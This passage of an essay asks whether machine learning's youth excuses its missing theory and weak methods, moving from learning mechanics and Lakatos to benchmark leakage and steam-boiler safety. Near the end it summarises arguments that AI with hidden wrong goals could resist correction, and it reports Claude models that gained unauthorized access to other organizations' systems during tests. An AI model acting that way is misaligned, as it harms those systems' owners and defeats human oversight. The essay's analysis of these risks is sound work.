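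Some of the evidence consists of simple laws that researchers found by measurement. One is that error falls smoothly as models get larger. Another concerns the error's sharpest curvature, which is how quickly its slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. When a typical network trains on all its data at once with step size η, this curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. On a simple bowl-shaped surface, any greater curvature would make each step overshoot by more than the one before. Theorists can now explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but not why it rises.

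Different networks also turn out alike. When researchers started two image generators of different designs from the same random noise, the pictures were nearly identical. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that a simple explanation exists, though they admit that how similar two networks look on the inside depends a good deal on how one measures it.

The remaining evidence comes from the settings that engineers choose before training, and it includes the theory's most useful result so far. One of these settings is the step size η, which wastes computation if it is too small and makes training fail if it is too large. Engineers find a good value by trying several, which takes little computation for a small network but too much for a very large one. They would like to find the best value on a small network and reuse it on a large one, but under the usual set-up the best value shrinks as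 the network gets wider.

A simple calculation explains why. Take a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The most common training methods for language models shift every weight by roughly η at each step, whatever the size of the error. Each shift is in the direction that improves the output, so their effects add up instead of cancelling:

change in output ≈ n × η × typical size of an input

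If a network is twice as wide, the same step size η changes the output by twice as much, so engineers should halve η. The starting weights are random, so their effects mostly cancel, and the sum of those effects grows only in proportion to √n, where n is the width. Engineers should therefore shrink the starting weights in proportion to 1/√n, but the step size in proportion to 1/n.

Simon and colleagues write the general rule as η = η₀ · width^c, where η₀ does not depend on width and the exponent c comes from theory. For the layers described here c is −1, but some other layers need a different value. If 0.004 works best for a network 256 units wide, the rule gives 0.00025 for one sixteen times as wide, at 4,096 units. In a 2022 experiment on transformers, the best setting fell as width increased under the usual set-up, but stayed nearly constant once the researchers applied rules of this kind.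 The full theory strictly covers only infinitely wide networks, and does not completely explain why the rules work so well at the widths people use.

### Objections to the theory

*Quick paper review*, a critical review on the Alignment Forum, finds the paper's case that there will be some theory more convincing than its case that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer writes that theorists have so far mostly explained things people already knew. The main exception is the step-size rule, which engineers could have found by experiment or with a toy model. The calculation above is such a toy model, so this is a fair criticism of the heavier mathematics. It doesn't count against the rule itself, which is close to what Rahimi meant by a simple theorem.

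The reviewer adds that learning mechanics offers no hope of working out what any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their subject to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and they think people will need all three. They also don't expect to explain large language models soon. They hope for "local theories" of particular parts, of which the step-size rule is one.

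Some critics say we need a theory of data instead, since a network can learn only what its data contains. Simon and colleagues reply that we need both. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Quick paper review* went further and took the difficulty of applying an impressive body of theory to the largest models as a sign that the answer must be in the data. The reviewer asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. Each machine on LeCun's list turned out to obey laws that fit on a page. Nobody knows yet whether a language model's abilities also follow laws that short, or whether a full account of them would be nearly as long as the model.

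Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, which would make their work pointless. They answer that theory is already useful, that the breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that anyone overseeing AI systems will want a theory people can read. The mathematical results of 2026 make it more likely that AI will do much of the proving. But most of the year's famous results settled conjectures that somebody had already stated precisely, and deep learning theorists often have no such conjecture to prove. For example, they have no agreed definition of a "feature", although most of them study features in some way.

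### How soon a theory might come

These precedents show that a technology can work for a long time before anyone finds a theory that explains it, so the lack of a theory of machine learning in 2026 is no reason to think there is none to find. They don't make a theory certain, because they include only technologies that eventually got one.

These cases give almost no support to the idea that theory will come soon. The two shortest gaps are three years each, and in both cases the scientists had a head start. Kepler had published a book on optics four years before anyone tried to patent the telescope, and Joukowski could use sixty-year-old equations. The steam engine had the longest gap, and it is probably the closest match to deep learning because its builders started with the least theory.

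Steam engineers did not know the basic laws of heat, but deep learning researchers already know the basic laws of their systems because, as *Thoughts on learning mechanics* points out, they wrote the training program themselves. This difference could either shorten the wait for a theory or lengthen it. Because billions of parameters interact, deep learning is hard to analyze, much like turbulent water, where physicists knew the equations but could not solve them. They still made useful progress. In 1883, nearly forty years after the equations took their modern form, Osborne Reynolds found that engineers could predict whether flow in a pipe would be smooth or turbulent from a single number, calculated from the pipe's width and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. Simon and colleagues compare their work on training settings to this number, and partial results of that kind may be the most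 that theorists can expect for some time.

The better reasons to expect a theory soon come from deep learning. Experiments are cheap, researchers can record everything that happens in a network, and many more people are working on the problem. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be able to answer ten open questions within a decade. One is whether theorists can predict how steeply a model's error will fall with size before anyone has trained a model to measure it. As of November 2026, they could not do so reliably in realistic cases. If they still can't in 2036, LeCun may yet be right that theory follows practice, but the theory could take much longer to arrive. Carnot's theory of heat engines came 55 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

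## When a field's youth excuses weak methods

People also use machine learning's youth to excuse careless experiments, such as those that never compare a new method with the old one. This is different from excusing a missing theory, because researchers may have to wait for somebody to discover a theory but could run the comparison now.

### Leniency for new ideas

The best-known philosophical argument for judging new work less strictly comes from Imre Lakatos. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he wrote that "one must treat budding programmes leniently". He was arguing against the idea that scientists should drop a theory as soon as an experiment contradicts it.

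A research programme, in Lakatos's sense, is a series of theories that share a core. Newton's laws were the core of one. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and changed some other assumption. They found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. Lakatos called a programme progressive if such changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. He called it degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures after the event.

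One of his examples is a claim that the English physician William Prout made in 1815, that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious counterexample. Prout's followers replied that the samples were impure and spent decades trying to purify them. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. In fact, natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one:

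(3 × 35 + 37) ÷ 4 = 35.5

The two kinds behave alike in chemical reactions, so no chemical method could separate them. Physicists worked this out only after 1910. Lakatos thought there had never been a good reason to give up Prout's programme, although it had looked hopeless for much of a century.

In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a collection he edited with Alan Musgrave, Lakatos wrote that we should shelter a new programme from a powerful rival only "for a while", and only if it would count as progress in the rival's absence. He thought it cruel to demand strict tests of a programme's first versions, since it can take decades of theoretical work to reach a version worth testing.

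Niels Bohr's model of the atom shows what this leniency covered. Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, although accepted physics implied that a circling electron should lose energy and fall in. Alfred Fowler had produced a series of spectral lines in a tube of hydrogen and helium, and Bohr's model did not allow hydrogen to produce them. Bohr answered that they came from helium, and predicted that they would appear in a tube with no hydrogen at all. They did. Fowler then pointed out that the wavelengths were still slightly wrong. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, which made the frequencies of the helium lines exactly four times those of the matching hydrogen lines. When he let the electron and the nucleus circle their common centre of gravity, the ratio became

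4 × (1 + m/M(H)) ÷ (1 + m/M(He)) ≈ 4.0016

where m is the mass of the electron and M the mass of each nucleus. Fowler admitted that Bohr was right.

Physicists tolerated Bohr's theory even though it contradicted what they knew, but they did not lower their standards for measurement. Fowler's measurements were accurate enough to reveal an error of four parts in ten thousand, and Bohr had to account for it. A machine learning researcher can therefore cite Lakatos to ask for patience with a strange idea, but not to excuse a badly run test of it.

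Neural networks became the kind of programme he wanted to protect when most researchers gave up on them in the 1990s. Deep learning has since become the established programme, so today his rule would protect its competitors.

### How long is a while?

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and persistent critic of Lakatos, asked how long a young programme should be sheltered. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to begin a long period of progress. Feyerabend argued in the same collection that without a time limit, Lakatos's standards forbid nothing, because a scientist can always say that success is still to come. With a limit, the original complaint about hasty rejection applies again: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

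An embarrassing case supports him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Peter Urbach argued in 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were a degenerating programme. In 1987, James Flynn reported that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next within the same populations, a rise that heredity could not explain. A funder who had given the environmental programme ten years from 1974 to recover would have stopped funding it three years before Flynn's report.

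Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not telling scientists which ones to work on. They could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted it was doing badly. Feyerabend thought this was anarchy under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Lakatos's position to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. Lakatos died in 1974, and his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain no developed answer. Musgrave attempted one in 1976, arguing that the method can be used to advise the scientific community as a whole, even if it cannot justify telling any one scientist to quit. The encyclopedia still treats the problem as open.

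Musgrave's approach seems good enough for most practical purposes, because a community can withdraw its support gradually. Suppose a funder halves a programme's share of the budget for every five years without a successful new prediction. After 20 years the programme has a sixteenth of its original share, which may keep a few committed people at work. Feyerabend could object, correctly, that five years is arbitrary. But the rule still forbids spending most of the budget on an idea that has been failing for decades.

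Even at his most lenient, Lakatos required scientists to admit their failures. This makes his argument hard to use in defense of machine learning's methods, because many complaints against the field are about unreported failures.

### Faults that time can cure

A fair way to decide whether youth excuses a fault is to consider what fixing it would require. A new field deserves some patience if the fix requires a discovery or people who need years of training, but its age doesn't matter if researchers already know the fix and could apply it immediately.

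| Fault | What would fix it | Does youth excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| No theory of why a method works | A discovery | Yes |
| Unsettled concepts, such as "interpretability" | Research, then agreement | Mostly |
| Too few experienced reviewers | Years of training | Yes, while the field grows quickly |
| No comparison with a well-tuned older method | More experiments | No |
| Test examples in the training data | Separating the data first | No |
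| Failed attempts left out of the paper | Reporting them | No |

Other sciences had worked out most of the remedies before machine learning had its first conference. Ronald Fisher, for example, published *The Design of Experiments* in 1935. The remedy for unreported failures came later, and even a field as old as medicine was slow to adopt it. Psychologists were discussing the problem by the 1970s, but leading medical journals waited until 2005 to require that clinical trials be registered in advance.

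Leaving out failures can do a surprising amount of damage. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 versions of a program on 1,000 questions, and every version would get 80% right in the long run. Chance alone will make the scores vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. The laboratory can therefore report about 82.4% without improving anything. In practice the gain is smaller, because versions of one program tend to make the same mistakes, but many papers claim improvements of about this size.

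The expense of experiments is sometimes a better excuse for weak methods than a field's youth. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest combined several new techniques, and its inventors did not test what each one contributed. Other researchers later found some of them unnecessary. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) accept that the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for those tests was perhaps not worthwhile. But they add that in many cases better practice would take only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing.

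### Programs without explanations

Researchers have complained about methods in AI for more than fifty years, long enough to check whether the faults went away as the field got older. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a critical survey of AI by James Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow. In his reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed the point of the subject, but he also listed faults in the field that he considered real.

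The worst was what McCarthy called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and announces it in a paper, often without coherently explaining how the program works. His example was a newsletter that printed the results of a computer chess tournament as if the programs were human players whose thoughts nobody could inspect. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position it was, and how a later program might recognize similar positions.

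The field's youth did not excuse this, because the programmers had the code in front of them. McCarthy did not use youth as an excuse either. He judged that AI was making solid progress, perhaps faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences, and he attributed this pace to the difficulty of the problem.

Researchers partly ended the practice of publishing scores without methods. The speech-recognition contests of the late 1980s required every team to share its methods, and most academic papers now describe theirs in detail. But companies have revived the practice by publishing the scores of commercial models while keeping the training data and much of the design secret. People outside the company therefore lack the information they need to find out why such a model got a question wrong.

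Drew McDermott warned his colleagues in 1976, as Lipton and Steinhardt recall, that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble". He complained about the names researchers gave to parts of their programs. If a programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, readers may assume it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

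This would have been the easiest fault to fix, but researchers did not fix it. Forty-two years later, Lipton and Steinhardt found papers about "thought vectors", a "consciousness prior" and programs with "curiosity". They also pointed out that "reading comprehension", once a grand challenge of AI, had come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. On one such dataset of news stories, a program could answer 73% of the questions by looking at a single sentence, and only 2% required more than one; the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. McDermott might have objected to the name "reasoning model" too, though a model that proves theorems deserves it far more than any program of 1976 did.

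### From no experiments to too many of one kind

Paul Cohen and Adele Howe reported in 1988 that AI researchers usually just described their programs and rarely published evaluations of them. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, Cohen and Howe urged their colleagues to ask why a program works, when it won't, and whether the design decisions were justified. That year Pat Langley, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, published an editorial called "Machine Learning as an Experimental Science". He encouraged researchers to run controlled experiments, in which they vary the program or the data and measure what changes.

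Researchers fixed this problem in 23 years, going from rarely testing their programs to almost always doing so. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, examined 152 papers from the 2011 meeting of ICML, one of the field's main conferences, and found that 148 (97%) included experiments.

Wagstaff complained about what the papers tested. Of the 148 papers, 55 used datasets from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, and 34 used only that archive or artificial data. Only one paper interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. The archive includes measurements of irises and descriptions of mushrooms, which a great many researchers had competed to classify with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. The scores were also hard to interpret, because an accuracy of 80% might be enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which wild mushrooms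 are safe to eat.

Jaime Carbonell, who later edited *Machine Learning*, had made much the same complaint about easy data in 1992, referring to the Irvine datasets. By 2011 Langley, who had asked for experiments in 1988, was criticizing "mindless comparisons among the performance of algorithms", which revealed little about why one algorithm worked better than another. Researchers had followed the easiest part of his advice. They could produce a table of scores in an afternoon, but finding out why the scores differed might take months and wasn't necessary for publication.

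Wagstaff complained that machine learning had too little effect outside the field, and proposed six challenges, including a human life saved by a program's diagnosis and $100 million saved through better decisions. That complaint has lost much of its force now that so many people use machine learning every day. She also found that published results were hard to compare because the field had "no standard for reproducibility". Researchers split their data in different ways, chose different settings and reported different measures.

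### Improvements that disappeared

By 2018 almost everyone ran experiments, and Lipton and Steinhardt asked whether authors knew what had caused their results. They described four bad habits: presenting guesses as explanations, failing to identify the source of an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and using words loosely. One of their examples of a guess that other papers repeated as fact is the usual explanation of batch normalization, which came up in the 2017 dispute over whether machine learning was alchemy.

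Their best example of a misidentified source concerns LSTMs, the predecessors of transformers. Several papers had reported that new designs worked better than the standard LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997. But when Gábor Melis and colleagues adjusted the settings of every design with equal care, the standard LSTM performed best. The earlier researchers had tuned their own designs more thoroughly than the LSTM. A few more days spent tuning the LSTM would have shown them that their designs were not an improvement.

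The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method, illustrates the misuse of mathematics. It included a theorem about problems simpler than the ones people use Adam for, and other researchers later found an error in the proof. Engineers kept using Adam because it worked, so the theorem had contributed little except an impression of depth. Lipton and Steinhardt included their own papers among the bad examples. Steinhardt, for instance, admitted adding a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with his algorithm.

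Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's draft objected that a quick and messy field may learn faster than a slow and tidy one such as economics, where researchers can spend years revising a single paper. Lipton and Steinhardt replied that much of the carelessness resulted from the field's success and so could not have caused it. Many of the papers that made deep learning work were careful studies of how to train networks. The pair also credited the field with far higher standards of reproducibility than it had a decade earlier.

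Herrmann and colleagues, whose 2024 position paper calls machine learning a "maturing science", collected more than a dozen studies in which earlier claims did not hold up. One reviewed programs that predict patients' illnesses or outcomes and found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Another compared methods of predicting how long patients would survive. It showed that changing the datasets, the measure of success and the way scores were combined could give almost any method, including a simple baseline, almost any rank.

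This flexibility makes it risky to trust a comparison by the inventor of one of the methods. Herrmann and colleagues recommend neutral comparisons, in which people who know all the methods about equally well settle the design beforehand. They also want authors to admit that most experiments in the field are exploratory, meaning they suggest hypotheses but don't yet confirm them. They warn that adding significance tests won't make a biased experiment sound.

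Herrmann and colleagues borrow the idea of a maturing science from psychologists, who have suggested that a field may be too immature for strict tests of its hypotheses. Immaturity is a weaker excuse for machine learning than for psychology. Herrmann and colleagues themselves note that machine learning researchers usually experiment on programs instead of people, which gives them more control, larger samples and lower costs.

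### Leaks and faulty benchmarks

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers gets into training, so that the program does well on the test but not on new cases. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2023 that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields that use machine learning, including medicine and political science. In research on predicting civil wars, for example, several papers had found that complex programs were far better than logistic regression. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. Many of the affected papers were written by researchers in fields much older than machine learning, and the age of those fields had not prevented the errors.

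Large language models have made leakage harder to avoid because their developers train them on much of the public internet, which may include the questions and answers of any published test. This problem is new, so it seems fair to give researchers some time to deal with it. However, they have had part of the remedy since the speech-recognition contests, which tested systems on unseen recordings.

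SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, had both leaked and faulty tasks. A model had to fix a bug in a project, and automated tests checked whether it had succeeded. OpenAI had paid programmers to screen the tasks before releasing this version in 2024. In February 2026 it examined 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed and found serious defects in 59% of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that leading models could reproduce details of the original fixes for some tasks, presumably because they had seen them in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

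OpenAI found defects in about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. Faulty checks understate a model's ability and memorized answers overstate it, so a score on such a test could be wrong in either direction. A rise from 70% to 80% over two years would still be decent evidence of progress, but a difference of one or two points between rival models would mean very little.

Many benchmarks have less obvious weaknesses. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review the validity of 445 benchmarks for language models, meaning whether each one measures what it is supposed to measure. Many were presented as tests of something broad, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear definition of it. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. The field's youth may excuse the missing definitions, since people have argued about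 the meaning of "reasoning" for centuries, but not the missing statistics, which students learn in an introductory course.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes unreported attempts on a much larger scale than most academics could manage. Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to publish. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If the 27 versions had been equally good and their scores independent, the best score would have been about two standard deviations too high through luck alone. Meta had plenty of experienced researchers, so it would be hard to blame this practice on the field's youth.

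### Newcomers or rewards

The youth excuse is most plausible when it rests on the field's growth. Many researchers are new and may not know what earlier ones learned from their mistakes. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that rapid growth also leaves too few experienced reviewers. A beginner may let a meaningless theorem through, and an expert with too many papers to read may rely on a checklist.

*Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020), a report on a workshop at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, adds that many researchers have never taken a course in research methods. They learn from a busy supervisor, other students and the reviews they receive. A student whose reviewers demand better scores may conclude that doing science means getting better scores.

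The faults do not seem to come mainly from growth. McCarthy and McDermott were criticizing a field small enough that most of its leading people knew one another, and Carbonell's 1992 complaint came while attendance at AI conferences was falling. Later critics do not blame only beginners either. Lipton and Steinhardt took most of their examples from well-established researchers, but they did so to spare junior ones, so their selection does not show which group was worse.

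NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its reviewing is. In 2014, two separate committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed on 26% of them. As Sodhani and colleagues recount, this implied that a second committee would probably have rejected most of the papers the first accepted. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and the two committees disagreed on 23%. Growth had evidently not made the decisions more random, but it may still have made the reviews worse, since two careless committees can agree to accept a flawed paper.

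The direction of the errors is better evidence. Beginners who didn't know how to run an experiment would sometimes make their own method look worse than it is, yet the published errors overwhelmingly favour the new method. Authors tune their own program more carefully than its rivals, leave out the datasets where it did badly, and search harder for a bug when the result disappoints them. They can do this without being dishonest, because a reward for good scores gives them a reason to stop checking as soon as the scores are good.

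Researchers have strong incentives to publish often and to please reviewers and investors. Sodhani and colleagues report that several leading professors published more than 80 papers in 2019, and that students often need publications even to get into a doctoral programme. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of the system but knew what reviewers liked. Investors sometimes funded a company on the basis of a single paper, and in Lipton's experience they were attracted to research that had been in the news.

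Growth and rewards probably make each other worse. When thousands of people compete for the same jobs, employers have less time to read their papers and are more likely to count them. Even so, the remedy depends on the cause. Courses and time should help if the problem is inexperience, but if it is the rewards, each new generation will learn the same habits until somebody changes what gets a paper accepted.

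Conference organizers have tested the second idea. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and began to expect, but not require, authors to share their code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from just under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, though the field was only a year older and still growing quickly. In 2021, the conference opened a track for datasets and benchmarks, which gave people a reason to examine the tests as well as the programs.

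These reforms have done more for reproducibility than for replication. With the original code, another researcher can run the same program and get the same number. To replicate a finding, someone has to reach the same conclusion independently, perhaps with different data, which takes much longer. Reviewers often reject such work because it contains nothing new. Herrmann and colleagues therefore suggest that journals and conferences appoint replication editors and give replication awards, neither of which requires the field to mature first.

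## Immature science in products already in use

A weak experiment on a laboratory program mostly wastes other researchers' time. If a company relies on the same kind of experiment to decide that a product is safe to sell, its customers bear the risk. Some people therefore answer the plea for patience by arguing that when a science is immature and many people already use its products, developers should take more care than they would with a well-understood technology. Lakatos's leniency rule is compatible with this argument, because it protects new theories from hasty rejection but doesn't exempt new products from inspection.

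The argument depends on how much people can learn from tests. Suppose a developer runs a program n times without a serious failure. The true failure rate could still be about 3/n, since a program that fails that often has about a 5% chance of getting through all n runs:

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

A program that completes a thousand runs without failing could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. That may be acceptable if one hospital uses the program twice a week. If people use it a hundred million times a day, it would fail 300,000 times a day at that rate.

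More tests lower the limit, but only if they resemble how people will use the product. An engineer can load a small steel beam until it bends and calculate from the result what a large one will carry. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting from a language model's test results how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, or how a more capable successor will behave.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

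Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most extreme version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, reports their view that AI companies don't understand the software they are building and that their methods are closer to alchemy than to science. Rahimi had used the same comparison to ask for better experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the work has to stop. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build.

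Developers train a network until it behaves well, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, and developers can't yet tell which ones they have produced. A system with the wrong goals might act on them only when it is capable enough to resist correction. Other alchemists could learn from one who blew up his workshop, but they argue that nobody would be left to learn from this kind of failure and try again.

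The book argues that everyone will die if a company builds superintelligence "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", a condition quoted in a critical Lawfare review. Better understanding could therefore, in principle, remove the objection. But the argument rests mostly on the claim that the failure would be irreversible. Surgeons gave patients ether without knowing how it worked, and this was reasonable because they could see which patients did badly and adjust the dose.

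Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book offers little evidence and that nobody could test its case. This is partly fair. If a model behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares can count that as confirmation, and if it behaves well, they can say it isn't yet capable of doing otherwise. Good behaviour in a weak model is evidence that a strong one will be safe only if we would be less likely to see it when the strong one will be dangerous, and they think we would see it either way. Their view is therefore hard to test, but it could still be true. The view that strong models will be safe because weak ones have been is hard to test for the same reason.

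Another reply is that people learn to make a technology safe by building and using it. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that some serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a different defense of the company, written by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2026. He wrote that a company can do much more to raise the whole industry's standards if it is at the frontier. This argument is about influence, so it could hold even if nobody learned anything about safety from the models.

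Accidents provide better evidence that people learn from use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

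Anthropic learned from its products' use here, though in one case seven months late. Whether that is good enough depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe careful operation can solve the problem, and that things look grim to people who believe solving it takes much more than that.

### Steam boilers

Engineers put steam boilers into boats and factories decades before anyone had a sound theory of heat, so boilers are a fair test of whether people learn to make a dangerous machine safe by using it. James Watt kept his engines close to atmospheric pressure, partly because he thought high-pressure steam too dangerous. His patent ran out in 1800, and others began to build high-pressure engines, which were smaller and cheaper. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men, after an attendant left the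 safety valve fastened down. Trevithick then added a second valve and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low.

He responded after one accident with an obvious cause. American steamboat owners had hundreds of accidents and responded much more slowly. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke gives an official estimate of 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,563 people and injured 2,097.

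Most of the violence of a boiler explosion comes from the hot water. At 110 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 173°C. If the boiler splits, the pressure drops and the water is suddenly 73 degrees above its boiling point. About a seventh of it flashes into steam, which takes up about 200 times the space all the water had occupied.

Engineers disagreed about why boilers burst. Some believed that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others thought that slowly rising pressure could only tear a boiler open, and that a violent explosion needed some further cause. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, began to investigate with money from the US Treasury, the federal government's first grant for technological research. Its investigators burst iron and copper vessels on purpose and found that a gradual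 rise in pressure was enough. They also discovered that the taps engineers used to check the water level gave false readings when the water foamed, and they measured the strength of boiler iron at different temperatures. With that last result, an engineer could work out how much pressure a cylindrical boiler would bear:

stress in the iron = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

By the end of 1836 the Institute had published its findings and drafted a law. Congress acted only after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838, killing well over a hundred people. The law it passed that July required an inspection every six months but did not specify how inspectors should test a boiler, and steamboat explosions continued.

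A much stricter law followed in 1852. Engineers on passenger steamboats now needed a licence, and inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. Cold water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks instead of exploding. The law allowed 110 pounds per square inch in a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch walls. The formula above gives a stress of 9,240 pounds per square inch in the iron, about a sixth of what good boiler plate could bear, although the riveted seams were weaker. Deaths from explosions fell sharply over the next few years.

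Boiler explosions continued. In 1865 the *Sultana*, a badly overcrowded steamboat with a recently patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The federal law also did not cover factories. In Britain, private companies inspected and insured boilers, and some shared what they learned. In 1872 Marten published short accounts of explosions in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, with the permission of the inspection company that employed him. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. A crack had formed under an overlapping seam, where inspectors could not see it. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code, whose first edition is dated 1914.

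This history partly supports the view that safety comes from use. Without the accidents, nobody would have known which questions to ask, and Congress would probably not have paid for the research. But the Franklin Institute learned the most from explosions it caused deliberately, with no passengers at risk. Its investigators needed iron, furnaces and about six years, which someone could have given them in 1816.

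The history also shows that accidents cannot always be blamed on an immature science. Sixteen years passed between the Institute's findings and an effective law, and during that time people died in steamboat accidents that engineers already knew how to prevent. More research would not have helped much, because owners did not want the expense and many members of Congress doubted that the federal government had the right to interfere with private property.

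The precedent is least useful against Yudkowsky and Soares. Even the *Sultana* disaster left survivors, wreckage and an industry that could change its boilers, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would leave nothing comparable.

Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, compared steam boilers with the software that was beginning to control dangerous machines. She thought computers had caused few accidents so far because engineers had been cautious about using them for such work, and she warned that this use was increasing dramatically. A technology may therefore have a good safety record because people have rarely used it for dangerous work, and that record may not last once they use it for more.

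### Has interpretability had long enough?

Much of the case for caution about AI would disappear if mechanistic interpretability let people read a network's goals from its parameters instead of guessing them from its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that more than a decade of such work had produced returns that were "roughly nonexistent". They went through the main methods:

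| Method | What looked promising | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of what excites a neuron (2015) | Some neurons seemed to detect whiskers or other clear features | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Maps of the parts of an image that matter to a network | The maps highlighted sensible areas | Some maps barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network |
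| Sentences that excite a neuron in BERT, a language model (2021) | The sentences had a clear theme | The theme vanished with a different dataset |
| Tracing a task through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model (2023) | Researchers found components involved in the task | It took months, and the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | They split a network's activity into readable features | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests |

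Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the goal itself is unrealistic. A leading model's parameters fill a file of around a terabyte, and a person can work with perhaps a kilobyte, or one paragraph, at a time, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. A short summary would also leave out the unusual cases, where they expect the danger to be.

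This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model, but safety inspectors may not need a full explanation. A radiologist can find a fracture without a complete account of the patient's body. Similarly, just knowing whether a model believes what it is telling a user would be useful.

The result on sparse autoencoders is also less damaging to interpretability than it looks. For each input, a network produces a long list of internal numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

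x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature, and nearly all the f's are zero. The baseline that beat it at Google DeepMind was a linear probe, which gives each internal number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

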